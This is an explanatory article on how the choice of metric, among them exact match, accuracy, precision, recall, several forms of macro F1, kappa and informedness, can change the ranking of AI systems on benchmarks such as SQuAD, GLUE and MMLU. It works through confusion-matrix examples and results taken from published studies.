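# Does a model's benchmark ranking survive a change of metric? Exact match, accuracy, precision and recall on the same systems

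## What exact match, accuracy, precision and recall each count

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks used to compare AI systems. The results usually appear on a leaderboard, which ranks the systems by a single score. Benchmark designers make several choices about how to turn a system's answers into that score, and the name of the metric (exact match, accuracy, precision, recall, F1) describes only some of them. Two metrics can rank the same systems differently.

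An item is one question or example, such as a film review to classify as positive or negative, or a question about a paragraph from an encyclopedia. A program extracts the answer from the system's output. In one test in *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on language models, the program takes the text after "Answer:" and drops anything the model then wrote as the next turn of the dialogue. A rule compares the extracted answer with a reference answer, which the benchmark's designers count as correct, and gives the item a score, usually 1 or 0. A system's score is its average over all items, and systems are ranked by score.

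Accuracy is the share of all items that a scoring rule marks as correct. Exact match is accuracy under the rule that the system's text must equal a reference answer. The two are the same on a multiple-choice test where the answer is a letter. Precision and recall distinguish false positives from false negatives, which a single count of correct answers can't do.

### Counting right and wrong labels

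Suppose a system sorts 20 customer emails into "complaint" and "other". Five of the emails are complaints. The system labels four emails as complaints and is right about three of them. A confusion matrix sets out all 20 decisions by true class and by the label that the system gave:

| | System: complaint | System: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly a complaint | 3 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) | 5 |
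| Truly other | 1 false positive (FP) | 14 true negatives (TN) | 15 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

"Positive" here means only the class of interest. With more than two classes, the matrix has a row and a column for each, and the correct decisions lie on the diagonal. *Metrics and scoring*, the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, puts the true classes in the rows, whereas *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the system's predictions there. Reading precision off a published matrix therefore requires knowing which layout it uses.

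The four basic metrics are fractions of these counts:

| Metric | Formula | The email system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |

Precision is the share of the system's "complaint" labels that are right, and recall is the share of the real complaints that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two. A system that called every email a complaint would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. The ordinary average of those is 0.63, but F1 is only 0.40.

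F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It leaves out true negatives, so its value depends on which class is called positive. If "other" is the positive class, the same 20 decisions give an F1 of 0.90 instead of 0.67, while accuracy stays at 0.85. An F1 score for a two-class test therefore means little unless the author names the positive class. Precision is undefined for a label the system never uses, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. By default, scikit-learn returns 0 in this case.

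Since a metric reduces the matrix to one number, different matrices can have the same score. A second system that found all five complaints but raised three false alarms would also be right on 17 of 20 emails, with a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1.

Precision and recall have slightly different meanings on question-answering tests where a model may decline to answer. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the answerable questions it got right. A model that attempts 12 of 20 answerable questions and gets 9 right has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.45.

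### Averages over classes

Researchers often want one figure for all the classes together, and they can get it in two ways. A micro average pools the counts of every class before dividing:

micro precision = (sum of TP over classes) / (sum of TP + FP over classes)

For the emails this is (3 + 14) / (4 + 16) = 0.85, the same as the accuracy. When every item has exactly one true label and gets exactly one predicted label, each mistake is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class. The pooled totals of the two kinds of error are then equal, so micro precision, micro recall, micro F1 and accuracy are all equal, as Opitz proves. Reporting both accuracy and micro F1 on such a test therefore gives the same number twice. This holds only when every class is pooled. Some tests leave out a catch-all class such as "other", and micro F1 for the emails would then fall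 to 0.67, the F1 of the complaints alone.

A macro average computes the metric for each class first and then takes the plain mean, so that a small class has as much weight as a large one. For n classes,

macro recall = (recall of class 1 + ... + recall of class n) / n

Recall is 0.60 for complaints and 14/15 = 0.93 for the other emails, so macro recall, which many papers call balanced accuracy, is 0.77. Opitz interprets macro recall as an estimate of the chance that the system correctly labels an item picked at random from a randomly picked class. Accuracy estimates the same chance for an item picked at random from the whole test set.

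The gap between accuracy and macro recall depends on prevalence, the share of test items that belong to a given class. Here complaints have a prevalence of 0.25. If both classes had ten emails, accuracy and macro recall would be equal. The more uneven the classes are, the larger the gap can be.

Two formulas go by the name macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, as scikit-learn does. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the emails they give 0.785 and 0.789, but Opitz cites a proof that they can differ by as much as 0.5. "Weighted F1" averages the class F1 scores in proportion to prevalence, so it behaves much more like accuracy than like a macro average.

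### Scoring a written answer

When a model answers in words instead of choosing from a short list of labels, the benchmark's designers need a rule for comparing its answer with a reference answer. The most common pair of rules goes back to *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. *SQuAD* scored systems by exact match and by token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Token precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the system's answer. Token recall is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference answer, and token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

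In one of their examples, the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system's answer is "monsoon trough". The clean-up drops "the", which leaves four words in the reference, two of which appear in the system's answer. Token precision is 2/2, token recall is 2/4, token F1 is 0.67, and exact match is 0.

Most readers would probably accept "monsoon trough", so exact match looks harsh here. But token F1 also gives 0.67 to a wrong date, "19 October 1521", when the reference is "19 October 1512", because two of the three words match. It also ignores word order, so "dog bites man" gets full marks against "man bites dog".

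SQuAD's test questions have at least three human answers each. A system's answer is scored against each of these references, the best score counts, and the final figure is the average over questions. (Rajpurkar and colleagues call this "macro-averaged" F1, meaning an average over questions, not over classes.) To measure human performance, they took one person's answer as the prediction and the other people's as the references. Humans scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by token F1. Most mismatches came from one person including a phrase that another left out.

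Before either comparison, a program cleans up both texts. The official SQuAD script, which Hugging Face hosts, lower-cases everything and deletes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. *BOS Summary* still used the same recipe in 2026 to score QuAC, a question-answering test in dialogue form, so the convention has lasted a decade. It is harmless for most English answers, but because the script deletes punctuation without putting a space in its place, "3.5" becomes "35". In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian benchmark on clinical nutrition, removing articles also deletes the "A" of "vitamin A". Exact match is usually too strict, but here it is too lenient, because it treats "vitamin" and "vitamin A" as the same answer. Of the benchmark's 911 reference answers, 67 contain a free-standing "a". Its developers found token F1 essentially unaffected and plan to drop the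 step.

### Comparing two rankings

To say how far two metrics agree on the order of a set of systems, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938. It takes every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four systems form six pairs. If only two neighbours swap places, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the last system moves to first place, three pairs agree and three disagree, so tau is 0.

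On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues report exact match and token F1 for random guessing, two versions of a simple word-overlap baseline, their own trained model and humans. Both metrics give the same order on the test set, so all ten pairs agree and tau is 1. On the development set, the two overlap baselines tie at 20.2% token F1 but differ by a tenth of a point in exact match. A tied pair neither agrees nor disagrees, so plain tau drops to 0.9. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties. The two baselines are so close that this drop has no practical meaning.

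Swapping the top two systems lowers tau by the same amount as swapping the bottom two, though only the swap at the top changes which system wins. A single swap also lowers tau less as the list grows, so with ten systems, one swapped pair still leaves tau at 0.96.

### Which benchmarks report which number

Four of the best-known tests of language understanding all give a percentage or something that looks like one, but what goes into that score varies a good deal.

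| Benchmark | Test | Metrics | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Questions on a passage | Exact match and token F1 | Two numbers, side by side |
| GLUE | Nine sentence-level tasks | Accuracy on five; accuracy and F1 on two; correlation measures on two | Mean of the nine task scores |
| SuperGLUE | Eight harder tasks | Accuracy on five; accuracy or exact match together with a form of F1 on three | Mean of the eight task scores |
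| MMLU | Four-option questions in 57 subjects | Accuracy | Accuracy over all items |

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) chose its metrics task by task. It added F1 to accuracy for two paraphrase tasks because their classes were uneven, with 68% of pairs positive in one and 63% negative in the other. It did not add F1 for WNLI, a pronoun task, although 65% of that test set belongs to one class. For a task on whether sentences are grammatical, it used the Matthews correlation, which is (TP × TN − FP × FN) divided by the square root of (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN). This runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and the email system would get 0.58. GLUE's headline score averages this correlation with accuracies, although random guessing on a balanced two-class test gives a correlation of about 0 and an accuracy of about 0.5.

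*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the successor to GLUE, uses "exact match" in two senses. In ReCoRD, where the model fills in a missing name, the term has the same meaning as in SQuAD. In MultiRC, the model marks each answer in a list as true or false, and exact match gives credit only if the whole list is right. A model that marks nine answers out of ten correctly gets no credit for that question. The overall score weights all tasks equally, although they differ in size. ReCoRD has about 10,000 test items and the Winograd pronoun task has 146, so one pronoun item affects the overall score nearly seventy times as much as one ReCoRD item. Wang and colleagues chose equal weights because they lacked a fair criterion for any others.

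*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, reports accuracy pooled over all questions, and this choice determines at least one ranking in its results. GPT-3 Small scores 25.9% and GPT-3 Large 26.0%, but a plain mean of the four subject areas listed puts Small ahead, at 26.4% against 25.9%. Both models score close to chance, which is 25%, so this reversal is noise.

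"Accuracy on MMLU" does not specify how an answer is judged correct. For GPT-3, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as its answer. For UnifiedQA, a model trained on other question-answering sets, they took the option that shared the most words with the text it wrote. They report both results in one table under one heading. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a third rule, under which the model must write the letter itself. For *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a Hugging Face team ran three implementations of the test on the same models to compare the rankings. The rules can score the same answer differently. If B is correct, a model that gives "B" the highest probability of the four letters but begins its reply with a sentence of explanation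 earns the point under the probability rule and may lose it where it has to write the letter.

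## Theory: when two metrics must agree and when they can reverse a ranking

Part of the question can be answered with arithmetic, without running a model. Some pairs of metrics always rank any two systems in the same order. Other pairs can rank them differently, but only if the systems make different kinds of mistakes.

### Where no reversal is possible

Accuracy equals micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 when every item has one true label and the system gives every item one label. On a four-option test that meets these conditions, replacing accuracy with micro F1 changes neither the scores nor the order of the models.

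Micro precision and micro F1 can differ from accuracy when some labels are left out of the count, as happens when a model declines to answer. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions and gets 60 right, and another answers all 100 and gets 65 right. The second model leads on accuracy, 0.65 to 0.60. The first leads on micro precision, 0.75 to 0.65, and on micro F1, 0.67 to 0.65.

Accuracy and macro recall are also equal when all classes have the same number of items, so they can't disagree on such a test.

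Two-class tests allow a further guarantee that covers many more metrics. Suppose one system's recall is at least as high as another's on both classes. Both systems label the same items, so the better one has at least as many true positives and at least as many true negatives. Correcting enough of the weaker system's errors, one at a time, would therefore give it the same confusion matrix as the better system. Each correction turns a false negative into a true positive or a false positive into a true negative. A metric that never falls when a system corrects an error can't rank the weaker system higher.

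Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and macro recall all meet this condition. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) proves that the Matthews correlation and Cohen's kappa also meet it in two-class tests. Kappa is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), where "chance" is the expected accuracy of random guessing that uses each label as often as the system does. So these metrics can rank two systems differently only if each system is better on one of the classes, and comparing their recall on each class is enough to check this.

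The guarantee doesn't extend to three classes. Take 100 items in each of the classes x, y and z. The first system gets 51 right in every class, and labels its other x items as y, its other y items as z and its other z items as x. The second system gets 50 right in every class, and labels its other x and y items as z and its other z items as x. The first system has higher recall on every class, but its macro F1 (the mean of the class F1 scores) is 0.510, against 0.522 for the second. The second system uses the label y only when it is right, so its F1 on that class is 0.67, which raises its mean. Correcting some of the second system's errors isn't enough to produce the first system's confusion matrix, because some of the remaining errors also have to move from one wrong label to another.

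### A reversal on 1,000 items

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 100 of them positive. System A finds 50 of the positives and wrongly flags 9 negatives. System B finds 90 of the positives and wrongly flags 63 negatives. A third system labels every item negative.

| | System A | System B | Always negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives / false positives | 50 / 9 | 90 / 63 | 0 / 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.900 |
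| Precision | 0.847 | 0.588 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.629 | 0.711 | 0 |
| Macro recall | 0.745 | 0.915 | 0.500 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.624 | 0.692 | undefined |

A leads on accuracy and precision, and B leads on everything else. Neither system dominates, because B has higher recall on the positives and A has higher recall on the negatives (0.99 to 0.93).

Accuracy and macro recall weight the same errors differently. Compared with A, B finds 40 more positives and raises 54 more false alarms. Accuracy weights every item equally, so B loses by 14 items in 1,000. Macro recall divides the positives by 100 and the negatives by 900, so one extra positive counts as much as nine false alarms, and B wins easily. On accuracy, A is also only 0.041 ahead of a rule that labels every item negative. These results depend on the mix of classes, and with a large enough share of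 positives in the test, B would lead on accuracy too.

F1 is one member of a family of scores that combine precision and recall with different weights:

1/F_β = (1 − b)/precision + b/recall, where b = β²/(1 + β²)

F_β equals precision at β = 0 and F1 at β = 1, and it approaches recall as β grows. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, prove that if precision and recall rank two systems the same way, so does every F_β. If they disagree, the two systems tie at some value of β, which is about 0.76 for A and B. B therefore has the higher F1, but A leads by 0.74 to 0.63 on F0.5, which gives more weight to precision.

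With more systems, raising β moves the ranking from the precision order to the recall order, swapping two systems at a time. Piérard and colleagues found 44 different rankings along this path for 16 entries in a medical imaging challenge on brain aneurysms. Above a β of about 1.5, the ranking was identical to the one by recall. F2, a common choice for giving recall more weight, would therefore have ranked the entries by recall alone.

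### Partial credit for written answers

Exact match and token F1 can rank two models in opposite orders for a similar reason. Suppose model X matches the reference answer exactly on 50% of the items and shares no words with it on the rest, so it scores 50 on both metrics. Model Y matches exactly on 40% of the items and averages a token F1 of 0.5 on the others, so its exact match is 40 and its token F1 is 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70.

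An exact match always earns a token F1 of 1, which means that a model's token F1 can't be lower than its exact match:

token F1 = exact match + (share of inexact answers) × (average credit on those answers)

Y needs an average token F1 of only 0.17 on its inexact answers to overtake X. This is easy to reach. A six-word answer that contains both words of a two-word reference has a token F1 of 0.5. In SQuAD, human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, so those that missed an exact match still averaged an F1 of 0.43.

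Two models that phrase their answers similarly get similar partial credit, so token F1 will usually keep their exact-match order. Reversals are most likely between a model that writes short answers and one that writes full phrases. Neither formula measures whether the longer answers deserve the credit.

### One model, several cut-offs

Many classifiers give each item a score, such as an estimated probability, and label the item positive if the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off increases the number of items labeled positive, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls.

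A and B could be the same model. A would be the model with a high cut-off, under which it flags 59 items. B would be the model with a lower one, under which it flags the same 59 and 94 more. Of these 94 items, 40 are real positives, a share of 0.43. For each metric, a simple condition on this share determines whether the score goes up:

| Metric | Rises if the share of real positives among the newly flagged items is above | Limit, starting from A | From A to B |
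|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | the current precision | 0.85 | falls |
| Accuracy | one half | 0.50 | falls |
| F1 | half the current F1 | 0.31 | rises |
| Macro recall | the prevalence of positives | 0.10 | rises |

A developer who tunes the cut-off for accuracy will therefore set it higher than one who tunes it for F1, and much higher than one who tunes it for macro recall. If two teams submit equally good models to a leaderboard but tune them for different metrics, the winner depends on which metric the leaderboard uses.

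Gösgens and colleagues measured how often metrics disagree, using a model that predicts rain for Yandex's weather service. They applied six cut-offs to the model's probabilities, treated the results as six models, and compared them over 12 days of forecasts for ten minutes to two hours ahead. Accuracy and macro recall disagreed in 96.5% of the comparisons and accuracy and F1 in 41.0%, but F1 and the Matthews correlation in only 3.4%. This setup is close to the worst case by design. Lowering a model's cut-off can't reduce its recall on rain or raise its recall on dry weather, so one cut-off almost never beats another on both. The metrics would disagree less often on models that differ in skill.

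### Which metrics have which properties

Opitz compares metrics by five properties:

1. Monotonicity: another correct label never lowers the score, and another wrong label never raises it.
2. Class sensitivity: the effect of a correct or wrong label can depend on the class.
3. Class decomposability: the metric is an unweighted mean of one score per class.
4. Prevalence invariance: the score stays the same if a class becomes larger or smaller while the system makes the same proportion of each kind of error on it.
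5. Chance correction: a system that guesses at random can't score above a known limit, which depends only on the number of classes.

| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, micro F1 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
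| Macro F1 (mean of class F1 scores) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro F1 (from mean precision and mean recall) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kappa, Matthews correlation | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Macro recall is the only metric in the table with all five properties. Opitz still declines to call it the best, because a user may care about the share of correct labels on this particular mix of items, which accuracy measures. Metrics also differ in how strictly they correct for chance. With n classes, every random guesser has an expected macro recall of 1/n, and an expected kappa or Matthews correlation of 0 for any n. Its expected mean of class F1 scores is at most 1/n, which it reaches by using each label as often as that class occurs.

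Kappa and the Matthews correlation can rise when a system makes more mistakes. In an example from Opitz, a system labels 56 items from three classes and gets 12 right, which gives a kappa and a Matthews correlation of 0. It then labels ten more items, all from the second class, as the third. Accuracy falls from 0.21 to 0.18, but kappa rises to 0.02 and the Matthews correlation to 0.07. Both metrics subtract the accuracy expected by chance. The ten mistakes spread the system's labels over the classes, so chance accuracy falls from 0.21 to 0.16, which is more than the fall in real accuracy. Weighted F1 can also rise after a mistake, because another item from a class that the system handles well increases that class's weight, even if the system gets the item wrong.

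The example adds items to the test, whereas a leaderboard compares systems on the same items. For a ranking, it matters more whether a metric can fall when a system corrects an error. Kappa and the Matthews correlation can't fall this way with two classes, but Gösgens and colleagues prove that they can with three or more. Algebraically, kappa can do so only when it is already below zero, meaning the system does worse than chance. This is therefore a minor concern for kappa when ranking competent systems.

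Opitz's analysis also gives another case where a reversal is impossible. Rescaling a confusion matrix so that all classes have equal weight, which Opitz calls prevalence calibration, makes accuracy equal to macro recall. With n classes, kappa becomes (macro recall − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), so it always ranks systems in the same order as accuracy. Weighted F1 becomes the mean of the class F1 scores. The Matthews correlation still depends on how often the system uses each label, so it can give a different order.

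No list of properties can single out one metric for every purpose. Gösgens and colleagues prove that no two-class metric can have all three of these properties: it rises when a system corrects an error, it gives random guessers the same expected score however often they use each label, and simple rescaling turns it into a distance. (A distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two labelings that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.) Accuracy lacks the second property, and the Matthews correlation lacks the third. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) also separates structural properties, which can make a metric easier to interpret, from properties that reflect what a user needs in a particular application. For example, a hospital that screens for a disease needs to know how serious a missed case is, which can't be derived from axioms.

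### Two formulas called macro F1

The first macro F1 row in the table is the mean of the class F1 scores, and the second is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the second is never lower than the first, and that they are equal only if every class has the same precision as recall. The limit on the gap between them is 0.5 for an even number of classes and slightly lower for an odd number.

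The largest gaps occur when some classes have high precision and low recall and others have the opposite. Suppose a test has 100 items of class a and 10,100 of class b, and a system labels every a item correctly but also labels 10,000 of the b items as a. Class a has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and class b has the reverse. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the first formula gives 0.02. The average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the second formula gives 0.505, although the system labels only 2% of the items correctly.

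The two formulas can also rank systems differently. Opitz and Burst give an example in which classifier A scores 0.49 and classifier B scores 0.48 by the first formula, but A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.55 by the second. B, which leans more heavily towards one class, ranks higher only under the second formula.

For less lopsided systems the differences are small. In simulations where a classifier spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes, Opitz and Burst found gaps of up to 2 percentage points on unbalanced test sets. When the classes were balanced but the errors were uneven, the gap reached 0.8 points with 4 classes and 1.7 with 13. Gaps this small can still reorder systems with close scores on a leaderboard. Opitz reports that one team in a 2023 contest trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used the other formula. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of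 class F1 scores, and ask researchers at least to name the formula they used.

### How often the conditions for a reversal occur

These results show which pairs of systems can change places, but not what share of real pairs do. Any theoretical estimate of that share depends on an assumption about how systems are spread over the possible confusion matrices. Piérard and colleagues calculated how often precision and recall agree on two-class tests under different assumptions. If all confusion matrices are equally likely, the two metrics rank two thirds of pairs in the same order. If the prevalence is fixed and every combination of the two classes' recalls is equally likely, they agree on three quarters. Leaving out systems that do worse than chance, which few people would enter in a competition, lowers the figure to one half.

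They then looked at published results for about 60 methods of separating moving objects from the background in video, a two-class decision for every pixel. Across 53 videos, precision and recall ranked an average of 62% of the pairs of methods in the same order. This share ranged from about a third to more than four fifths across individual videos, so the rate of agreement isn't stable even for one task and largely the same methods. The value of β that puts the F_β ranking midway between the precision and recall rankings varied from 0.29 to 22.79, and the prevalence of foreground pixels predicted it poorly.

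These percentages describe one image task, where methods can freely trade false alarms against misses, and they count every swap in rank, even between methods with nearly equal scores. Measuring the rate for language models requires re-scoring their stored outputs, as Opitz did with the entries in a tweet sentiment contest.

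## Theory and simulation: how class imbalance changes each score

Accuracy and F1 ranked systems A and B in opposite orders on a test set of 1,000 items, 10% of them positive. Whoever collects a test set determines its share of positives, often unintentionally. Changing that share can reverse the ranking of two systems even if neither system changes.

System A finds 50% of the positives and system B finds 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of negatives a system wrongly flags, is 0.01 for A and 0.07 for B. Suppose these rates stay fixed while the prevalence of positives, p, varies.

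### Where the order flips

Accuracy is a weighted mean of the shares that a system gets right in each class:

accuracy = recall × p + (1 − false-positive rate) × (1 − p)

B classifies 40 percentage points more of the positives correctly and 6 points fewer of the negatives. If p is the share of positives, B has the higher accuracy when 0.40p > 0.06(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.06/0.46, or 13.0%.

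For F1, divide every count by the number of positives and write r for the number of negatives per positive, (1 − p)/p:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + r × false-positive rate)

This gives an F1 of 1/(1.5 + 0.01r) for A and 1.8/(1.9 + 0.07r) for B, which are equal at r = 15.4, a prevalence of 6.1%. Below that prevalence, A scores higher on both F1 and accuracy, and above 13.0%, B scores higher on both. In between, B has the higher F1 and A has the higher accuracy, as happened at 10%. B has the higher Matthews correlation above about 5.5%.

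| Positives | Accuracy, A / B | F1, A / B | Precision, A / B | Macro recall, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.985 / 0.930 | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.11 | 0.745 / 0.915 |
| 5% | 0.966 / 0.929 | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.40 | 0.745 / 0.915 |
| 20% | 0.892 / 0.924 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.745 / 0.915 |
| 50% | 0.745 / 0.915 | 0.66 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.745 / 0.915 |

Recall and macro recall don't change with class balance, because each class's recall depends only on the items in that class. Precision falls steeply as positives become rarer, but the ranking of systems by precision stays the same. Precision equals 1/(1 + r × false-positive rate/recall), where r is the ratio of negatives to positives, so the system with the higher ratio of recall to false-positive rate is more precise at every prevalence. That ratio is 50 for A and about 13 for B, so A is always more precise.

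One measured pair of recall and false-positive rate is therefore enough to calculate precision for any class mix. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting the result as a curve. In its example, a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 has a precision of 0.86 when 1% of items are positive and 0.06 when one in 10,000 is. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) notes that researchers often keep every rare item they have and only a sample of the common ones, so the precision they report is too high. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, a realistic test would need 10,000 labeled negatives for each positive, and adjusting the precision by formula requires far less labeling.

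These formulas assume that the rates stay fixed, which is safe only if the added or removed items resemble the others in their class. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish classifier of harmful text with the same cut-offs throughout. It wrongly flagged 5.5% of ordinary safe text but 85.5% of the "neutral" posts in a data set from the site Wykop, where many posts that moderators had left up were full of profanity. The formulas account for a change in the number of negatives, but not for negatives that are harder to classify.

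### Scores for systems that ignore the input

When 1% of items are positive, a rule that labels every item negative has an accuracy of 0.99, which is higher than A's or B's. This is the accuracy paradox, in which a system that detects no positives can score higher than one that detects many. A system is more accurate than this rule only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means its precision is above one half. A's precision reaches one half at a prevalence of 2.0%, and B's at 7.2%.

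F1 avoids this problem, since the always-negative rule scores 0, but it has a matching flaw at the other end. A rule that labels every item positive has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, which gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A classifier that flags every item as positive has an F1 of 0.02 when 1% of items are positive, 0.18 at 10% and 0.81 at 68%. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information about the items maximizes its expected F1 by flagging all of them. If a fraction p of n items are positive and it flags c items at random, it expects cp true positives, so its expected F1 is 2cp/(np + c), which rises with c. At 10% positives, flagging a tenth of the items at random gives 0.10, flagging half gives 0.17 and flagging all gives 0.18.

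The result also affects macro F1 when a test has many rare labels. Lipton and colleagues studied the tagging of medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If a classifier has lost the features that identify a rare term, the cut-off that maximizes macro F1 makes it apply that term very often, which librarians would not want.

Górski and colleagues tested their model on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts, 97% of which concern crime. On their test split, an always-positive baseline that flags "crime" on every input and never uses the other four categories has a micro F1 of 0.910, while their own model scores 0.927. Their model's lead over a rival in micro F1 was statistically significant, but both models score so close to the baseline that this metric hardly separates a good system from a useless one. They rely on macro F1 instead, where their model's apparent lead vanished once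 they tuned the cut-offs of both models.

### The baselines for two GLUE tasks

MRPC, one of GLUE's two paraphrase tasks, consists of pairs of sentences from news stories. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) reports that 2,753 of 4,076 training pairs (67.5%) and 1,147 of 1,725 test pairs (66.5%) are paraphrases. Calling every test pair a paraphrase therefore scores 66.5% on accuracy and 79.9% on F1. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) lists the same accuracy and F1 for this rule.

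All 17 systems that Wang and colleagues tested beat the rule on accuracy, but three have a lower F1. Two trained models in *Convolutional Neural Network Architectures for Matching Natural Language Sentences* (2015) also beat the rule on accuracy, at 68.4%, but fell below it on F1, at 79.7% and 79.5%. Most of these F1 shortfalls are half a point or less, so chance could explain them. Even so, an F1 near 80% on MRPC is no evidence that a system can recognize a paraphrase.

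One pair of GLUE systems differs by more. A multi-task model with CoVe word vectors (taken from a translation model) has an accuracy of 71.5% and an F1 of 78.7%. A single-task model with an attention mechanism has 68.5% and 80.3%, so F1 reverses their order. Since the class counts are known, these two scores determine the whole confusion matrix. The number of errors follows from the accuracy, and

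2TP = errors × F1 / (1 − F1)

| | CoVe model | Attention model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| F1 | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| Recall on paraphrases | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Recall on non-paraphrases | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Macro recall | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The attention model labels more than 90% of pairs as paraphrases. It wins on F1 because it behaves almost like the always-positive rule, but it is far behind on macro recall.

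QQP, the other task, asks whether two questions from the site Quora mean the same. With 63% negatives, the baselines would be 63% on accuracy and 54% on F1. But Wang and colleagues note that the test set has a different class mix from the training set, and we can roughly estimate that mix from their results. Their best system has an accuracy of 86.5% and an F1 of 66.1%. By the formula above, its true positives make up 13.2% of the test items. Its errors make up another 13.5%, so duplicates are at most 26.7% of the test set, even if every error is a missed duplicate. Another system's true positives make up nearly 15%, so duplicates are at least that share. The test-set baselines are therefore between 73% and 85% on accuracy and between 25% and 42% on F1. One GLUE system has an accuracy of 79.1%, which is well above 63% but may be lower than the accuracy of a system that never predicts a duplicate.

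### Informedness and the experiments of Vickers and colleagues

Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, argue for informedness, a metric that gives no credit for guessing. In a two-class test, informedness (also called Youden's J) is recall minus the false-positive rate. This equals 2 × macro recall − 1, so informedness ranks systems exactly as macro recall does. A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.83 at any prevalence, while the always-positive and always-negative rules both score 0.

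With three or more classes, informedness scores each prediction like a bet. If the predicted class makes up a share s of the items, a correct prediction adds 1/s and a wrong one subtracts 1/(1 − s), so guessing scores zero on average. The metric weights each class by how often the system predicts it, so it may no longer agree with macro recall.

Their first experiment simulated a classifier that gives the right label with probability q and otherwise draws a label at random in proportion to the class shares. With two classes, one of which has share p, the expected accuracy is q + (1 − q)(p² + (1 − p)²), so a classifier with q = 0.5 scores 0.75 on an even test and 0.91 on one with a 90/10 split. Expected macro recall and macro F1 are both (1 + q)/2, or 0.75, whatever the split, and expected informedness is q. The plots in the paper show the same pattern, and the Matthews correlation matches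 informedness there because the simulated classifier is equally skilled on every class.

This design can't produce a rank reversal because, on any single test, each of these metrics rises with q. The simulation does show that classifiers with the same skill can have an accuracy of 0.91 on one test and 0.75 on another, which matters when comparing scores across tasks.

For their second experiment, Vickers and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on each GLUE task and compared it with a guessing baseline. Some of the results, all multiplied by 100:

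| Task | Accuracy, DistilBERT / guessing | Informedness, DistilBERT / guessing |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 79.7 / 58.1 | 57.0 / 1.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.5 / 51.4 | 81.0 / 2.8 |
| MRPC | 84.2 / 56.7 | 69.4 / −1.1 |
| QQP | 77.4 / 53.5 | 77.4 / 0.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 57.6 / 49.9 | 14.7 / −0.3 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 56.3 / 51.8 | −43.1 / 2.0 |
| Mean of all columns | 74.9 / 45.7 | 52.0 / 0.6 |

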